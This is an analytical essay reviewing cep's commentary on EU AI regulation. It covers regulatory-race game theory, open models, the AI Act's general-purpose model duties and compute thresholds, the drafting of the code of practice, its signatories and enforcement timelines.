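| --- | --- | --- |
| **Oligopoly** | Aggressive focus on development; regulation aimed at potential | Aggressive focus on development; regulation based on risk |
| **Competition** | Focus on applications that people want; regulation aimed at potential | Focus on applications that people want; regulation based on risk |

They concluded that when one state fails to regulate, the best response for others is not to regulate either. This can produce a Nash equilibrium, in which no state gains by changing its policy alone, even though all would be better off changing together. They therefore considered international coordination indispensable.

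The matrix can't establish this. Its rows and columns are circumstances, and a government can't simply choose to have a global champion. It also has no payoffs and no second state. If anything, it counts against the paper's main recommendation. In it, a state with champions regulates the same way under oligopoly and competition, so more competition would do nothing to stop governments from undercutting each other's rules.

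The conclusion could still be right. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and both have champions. Because models cross borders, each state that adopts strict rules makes both states safer, which is worth 2 points to each. Strict rules also cost the state that adopts them 3 points, because its developers fall behind. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not cep's. The first number in each cell is A's result:

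| Illustrative payoffs | B is strict | B is lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is strict** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A is lax** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B is lax, A gets −1 with strict rules and 0 without them. If B is strict, A gets 1 with strict rules and 2 without them. A therefore does better by being lax in either case, and so does B. Both end up with 0, although each would get 1 if both were strict. This problem arises only if strict rules cost between 2 and 4 points. If they cost less than 2, each state benefits from adopting them whatever the other does. If they cost more than 4, both states are better off without them.

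If B has no champions, however, it loses only 1 point by adopting strict rules. B then does better overall by regulating, whatever A does, so mutual non-regulation is no longer an equilibrium. A stays lax and gets 2 points, instead of the 1 it would get if both were strict. A therefore has no reason to join the international agreement that Küsters and Vöpel wanted unless B can pressure it.

B might do this through access to its market. Küsters and Vöpel hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules to sell in Europe and other governments then copy those rules. The more A's developers have to follow B's rules anyway, the less A gains by staying lax.

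### Does the EU have champions?

The advice for the EU therefore depends on whether it has champions, and Küsters and Vöpel answered both yes and no on the same page. They named Mistral and Aleph Alpha as promising champions that France and Germany were protecting. A paragraph later, they described the EU as having no providers of its own, so that it would benefit from strictly regulating foreign ones.

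The two could be reconciled if Mistral and Aleph Alpha were national champions and the matrix is about global ones, but the matrix would then imply that France and Germany should have wanted strict rules, and they wanted the opposite. It is probably a mistake to treat the EU as one player. France and Germany had companies to protect, and a government without one had less to lose from strict rules. The November dispute looks like a version of the second game played inside the Council, although this doesn't explain why Italy joined in.

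cep's view of Mistral soon changed. By March 2024 the company had a partnership with Microsoft, and Küsters and Kullas (2024), in *Competition in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral could count as one "undertaking", the term in competition law for a single economic unit. On that reading, France had fought for a company that was becoming part of an American group's market power. In 2026 Küsters and Kullas called Mistral Europe's AI champion again, and put its valuation at €11.7 billion.

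### The case for open models

Küsters and Vöpel saw open models as a remedy for the rat race and a way for Europe to have language models under its own control. They meant models with widely available weights and known training data, a stricter definition of "open" than many companies use. A newcomer can build on such a model without paying to train one from scratch, which weakens the largest companies' advantage. Outside researchers can look for faults, and the recruitment firm could examine the training data itself or hire someone to do it. Küsters and Vöpel therefore wanted international rules to favour open models over closed ones.

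Open-source developers could be favoured without being exempted from the Act. The advocacy group Open Future had supported basic transparency and documentation duties for all foundation models, and argued in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* that a tiered law would not put open-source developers at a structural disadvantage.

The main argument against open models is that they can be misused. Hacker pointed to studies showing that people can easily remove a model's safeguards once they have downloaded it. He wanted to ban the open release of even moderately powerful models and allow access only through the developer's servers. Küsters and Vöpel did not answer this objection, although they listed the spread of instructions for biological weapons among the immediate dangers of AI. Openness helps researchers find a model's faults, but it also helps other people exploit them,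 and the developer can't recall the model after releasing it.

The economic half of their case has held up better. In 2024 Küsters and Kullas still described foundation models as a "winner-takes-most" market. Two years later they found several strong competitors, and attributed part of the change to open models from companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral. On some benchmarks the gap between open and closed models had shrunk from 8% to 1.7% in a year. They warned that the cost of the next generation of models could concentrate the market again, a risk Korinek and Vipra had also identified in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). But Küsters and Kullas reported that the race to build the most advanced models was continuing, now with more serious competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more competition would slow it down.

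## The final obligations, the compute threshold and cep's criticism of the code of practice

The deal of December 2023 became Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- It must keep technical documentation on the model, including its training and testing, and hand this to regulators on request.
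- It must give downstream firms the information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own duties.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The recruitment firm gains most from the duty to inform downstream firms. The developer must tell it at least what kind of data went into the model, where the data came from and how the developer selected it. But the methods for detecting bias appear only on the list of information that regulators can request, so a firm worried that its tool marks down older applicants has no clear right to see those methods.

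Developers of open models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform downstream firms. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and share the model, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. If the recruitment firm picks an open model, it can study the weights, but it loses its legal claim to information from the developer. The law's definition of openness is looser than that of Küsters and Vöpel, who wanted the training data to be known.

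Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties under Article 55, with no exemption for open models. Providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

### Two thresholds

A model poses a systemic risk under Article 51 if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model's actual capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). It must still notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model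 will cross it.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for what counts as a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. The Commission's consultation paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the final version spares many small developers. The guidelines are not binding, but Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes them as a de facto standard because they show how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

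A developer can estimate its position by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and another four to work out how the parameter should change. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

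GPT-3 therefore used about three times the compute threshold for a general-purpose model, but only about 3% of the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Much smaller models can cross the lower threshold if their developers train them for long enough. The Commission's guidelines use eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The top of that range is twice the compute used to train GPT-3.

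cep did judge the 10^25 line, though only in a paragraph. Küsters (2024), in *Vers une gouvernance robuste de l'IA en Europe* ("Towards robust AI governance in Europe"), called it increasingly inadequate to classify models by compute alone. Better algorithms and decentralised training let developers build powerful models without crossing a high threshold. He suggested adding standardised tests, evaluations of specific skills, or rankings such as Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He did not propose another number or say whether 10^25 was too high or too low.

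The law depends less on compute than this suggests. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission can change the threshold, add new ones, and designate a model below it because of its number of users or access to tools. Still, compute is the only automatic trigger, so a dangerous model that is efficient enough to stay below the threshold is not subject to the stricter duties until the Commission designates it.

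Compute also has the practical advantage that a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows a model's test scores until the model exists. Küsters did not discuss this. Chatbot Arena would be a particularly odd trigger, since it measures which answers people like. A model could do badly there and still be very good at finding security holes in software. Küsters's suggestion to test for particular skills is much better and would work well as a second trigger.

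### Three drafts and three comments

Articles 53 and 55 are short and general. The code of practice turns them into steps that providers can follow, and those that sign it can use it to show compliance. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

cep was one of these participants. Küsters sat in the working group on the risk taxonomy, the list of dangers that developers of systemic-risk models have to consider. In November 2024 he described the first draft as a "solid basis", according to cep's summary of the paper, *Towards Robust AI Governance in Europe* (Küsters, 2024). He wanted simpler rules and worked examples for small companies, and did not want heavy reporting requirements to put open-source developers at a disadvantage.

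The code could relieve small providers by exempting them from some rules, or by keeping the same rules for everyone and helping small providers meet them. Küsters thought competitiveness favoured exemptions and safety favoured equal rules, since a small company's model can pose a systemic risk too. He did not choose between them, although this was probably the most important decision the drafters had to make about small developers.

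His main addition to the taxonomy, taken from his polycrisis paper, was cascading risk, where a failure in one system sets off failures in others. He wanted developers to consider how closely a model is connected to other systems, whether a small change can have large effects, and how fast the damage would spread. He also wanted them to keep assessing risks after release, partly by collecting data on how people use the models.

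He was less worried about loss of control, where a provider can no longer control a powerful autonomous model. He considered the scenario speculative and suggested that a more balanced list might omit it and focus on making models explainable. But it is hard to see why a provider should examine the risk that a model disrupts the banking system and ignore the risk that nobody can stop it. Explaining a model's behaviour would help with both risks, but that is no reason to drop either from the list.

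One of Küsters's technical proposals came from an experiment he ran with Manuel Wörsdörfer. They put ethical questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with built-in content moderation and one without. They then repeated the questions after adding standing instructions based on German free-market thought. The instructions made almost no difference to the moderated version but clearly improved the unmoderated version's answers. Küsters suggested that the code might require such instructions. However, anyone can download the unmoderated version and delete them.

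Küsters appears to have misread who had to provide information under the draft's transparency rules. He objected that downstream firms would have to disclose a model's architecture and parameter count, which small companies might not know. Under the Act, the model's developer gives this information to downstream firms. He was therefore asking for relief from a duty that the recruitment firm did not have. Cutting the list of information in response would have left the firm knowing less about the model it was using.

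In *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, Küsters (2025) saw a "significant improvement" in the second draft, but still found some of the language ambiguous and the rules on when to release a model unclear.

Two months later Küsters thought the whole project might fail. He argued that the third draft was "largely limited to codifying the current practices of large American technology companies". *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* criticises the draft for watering down the taxonomy, severely restricting external audits, removing explicit protection for whistleblowers, replacing regular reassessments with ad hoc ones, and leaving it unclear when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes liable as a provider.

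The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also found the third draft considerably weaker than the first and thought the whistleblower protections had been "seemingly stripped back". It disagreed with Küsters about outside scrutiny, because the third draft made it harder than the second for companies to excuse themselves from independent assessment. The British trade association techUK (2025) likewise reported that the draft called for external evaluators and channels for staff to raise concerns.

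### What changed by July 2025

The experts published the final code on 10 July 2025, and the Commission followed with its guidelines eight days later. cep has no recorded comment on either.

Küsters got the threshold he had asked for on fine-tuning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, its duties are limited to the modification. The rule is in the guidelines rather than the code because the Commission had announced in March 2025 that it would deal with the question separately.

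If the recruitment firm fine-tunes a model of GPT-3's size on 100,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total, the training takes about 10^20 FLOP by the same formula. The firm would become a provider of the model at about 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times as much. Most small companies therefore need not worry about the developer's duties, although the firm remains the provider of a high-risk system.

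The rule gives small companies certainty because it uses a simple number, but it also has the weakness Küsters had identified in the 10^25 line. Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Someone who used a little fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, the danger Hacker had warned of in 2023, would not become a provider under the guidelines.

The final code is fairly demanding on outside evaluation. Independent experts must test a systemic-risk model unless the provider can show that the model is as safe as one already proven safe, or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators get access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*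 links the requirement for outside evaluation to the long-standing worry that companies judge the safety of their own models.

For auditing a company's procedures, as distinct from testing its model, the code relies on internal audit, with external auditors only "where appropriate", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Küsters had warned that dominant companies find internal audits easier to carry out, and that part of his complaint still applies.

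The final code protects whistleblowers better than he had feared. Signatories must have protections for them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code also does not change the EU's whistleblower directive, which the Act extends to people who report breaches. So even the third draft could not have removed their legal protection. It mainly put at risk the additional promises that companies would make to their staff.

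The first draft would have made providers update their risk assessments at least every six months. The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires lighter tests throughout a model's life and monitoring after its release. Providers must review their safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. For their most capable models, they must also send the Commission an updated report every six months, with some exceptions. This is close to what Küsters wanted, and much more than ad hoc checks.

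The taxonomy is a mixed result for cep. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Küsters had suggested leaving out loss of control. Signatories must also search for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and one of the characteristics they consider is whether a risk can cascade. That matches his request, but there were more than 1,000 participants, so it would be rash to credit cep with the result.

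Samwald and colleagues accept that simplified compliance should be possible for small providers of systemic-risk models, for example through exemption from some reporting. Few small companies will ever train such a model, so most benefit far more from the thresholds than from this clause.

### Who signed

The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, from a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called the third draft regulatory overreach. Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) similarly made the legal argument that the code threatened to go beyond the Act. The trade association's objection is some evidence against the view that the code mainly suited large American companies, though companies also complain about rules they can easily live with.

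Their signatures are somewhat better evidence. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused to sign and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The newest list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 full signatories. Eight are American, and at least as many are European, among them Black Forest Labs from Germany and Pleias from France. An earlier Commission list had 28 names. Both lists include the large American signatories as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European companies whose interests had dominated the 2023 dispute. One of the largest American companies has not accepted the code.

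This is weak evidence against the simplest version of cep's claim. The safety chapter, which Küsters criticised most, applies only to the few providers of systemic-risk models. A small European developer can sign the code, follow the chapters on transparency and copyright, and never have to commission an outside evaluation. Its signature is therefore little evidence of whether the safety rules would help or hurt it if it grew. Mistral's signature is more informative because the company aims to compete with the largest developers.

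cep was right that much of the code resembles what leading American developers already did. They had published safety frameworks before the law required any, so they have less to change than a newcomer. But turning the practice of the more careful companies into a common standard also puts pressure on the others. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute could find no published safety framework at all for several companies. Rules that merely copied existing practice would still demand a lot from those companies.

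Bitkom's concern was nearly the opposite of cep's. It welcomed the final code's focus on results and the freedom it leaves companies to choose their safety methods. But it thought the vaguely defined risks to society and fundamental rights created new legal uncertainty for European providers. The longer and stricter risk taxonomy that cep wanted could have increased this uncertainty unless it came with clear methods for measuring each risk.

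### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules during the first year. Its powers over new models began on 2 August 2026. Companies whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The Commission can now demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

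In his comment on the first draft, Küsters asked for penalties for companies that fail to notify a systemic-risk model, with an exemption for small firms, open-source developers and academics. The Act's fines already cover such failures and must be proportionate, but the Act exempts none of these groups.

Signing the code does not protect a company from any of this. Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, though the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Meta and other companies that did not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Much depends on whether the Commission's AI Office has enough capable staff to judge companies' claims of compliance, a concern that interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* also raised.

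The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, barely change the duties of model providers. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes them as changes to timing and procedure. However, the proposal would give the AI Office more to supervise, including certain systems built on a general-purpose model, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. In 2026 the chairs of the Parliament's two lead committees put forward a compromise text, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026).

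The timing matters most for the recruitment firm. The Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest. Under that timetable, the developer would have to explain its model to the firm well before the firm had to prove anything about its own tool.
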